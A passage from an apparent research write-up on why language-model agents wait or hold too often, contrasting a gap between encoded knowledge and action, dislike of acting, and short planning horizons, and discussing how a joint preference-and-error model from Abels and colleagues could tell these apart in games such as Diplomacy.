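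The "gap" in the title is the value a model loses when it doesn't choose the best action given the position encoded in its activations. Reasoning reduced this loss from 0.47 to 0.27 on the paper's scale, even though the encoded position became less precise. In three cases, the model walked into a wall and stayed where it was, although when asked separately it correctly reported that the way was blocked. These cases are only illustrations, but they resemble the shop agents that wrote down a diagnosis and did not change their orders. If a model waits because it doesn't act on information it already has, telling it more about the situation may not help.

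### Dislike of acting or short planning

An agent that dislikes acting and one that doesn't look far ahead can both wait too much, but they make different mistakes when some actions earn points immediately and others earn them later. In the table below, one agent considers only the current round. The other looks ahead correctly but counts every action as losing 3 more points than it does.

| Effect of acting | Total gain | Agent that looks one round ahead | Agent that dislikes acting |
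|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 1 now | 1 | acts | waits |
| Loses 4 now, gains 10 later | 6 | waits | acts |

Abels and colleagues' method can separate such explanations because it estimates preferences and decision errors together. Their model calculates each option's value from the agent's priorities and assumes the agent is more likely to choose options with higher values. Other terms allow for valuing later rewards less, looking only one round ahead, repeating the previous choice, and occasionally choosing at random. In their games, a small contribution to a shared fund could reflect little concern for the partner, planning only one round ahead, or valuing later rewards less.

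The method has no term for disliking action, but researchers could add one by giving the option to wait a constant bonus, regardless of that option's value. The term for repetition would help distinguish this bonus from a habit of repeating the last choice. In Diplomacy, both would make a unit that held last turn more likely to hold again, but only the bonus would favour a hold by a unit that has just moved. Invalid answers also need separate treatment. Abels and colleagues retried and then discarded them, but the Diplomacy software turned them into holds, which would inflate the fitted preference for holding.

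Their results also show why such a test needs realistic tasks. In one-off questions about dividing money, all three models valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own. In the games, they gave their partner's payoff almost no weight, and estimates from the questions consistently underpredicted how much the models would earn for themselves. Estimates from one game did help predict choices in the others. A model's answers to simple questions about whether to act may therefore poorly predict how often it waits in a long task.

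Even in a joint model, two explanations can fit the same choices equally well. Varying the number of rounds helps distinguish them, and Abels and colleagues used games of one to five rounds. In the last round there is nothing left to plan for, so a short planning horizon can't explain why an agent still passes up an immediate gain.
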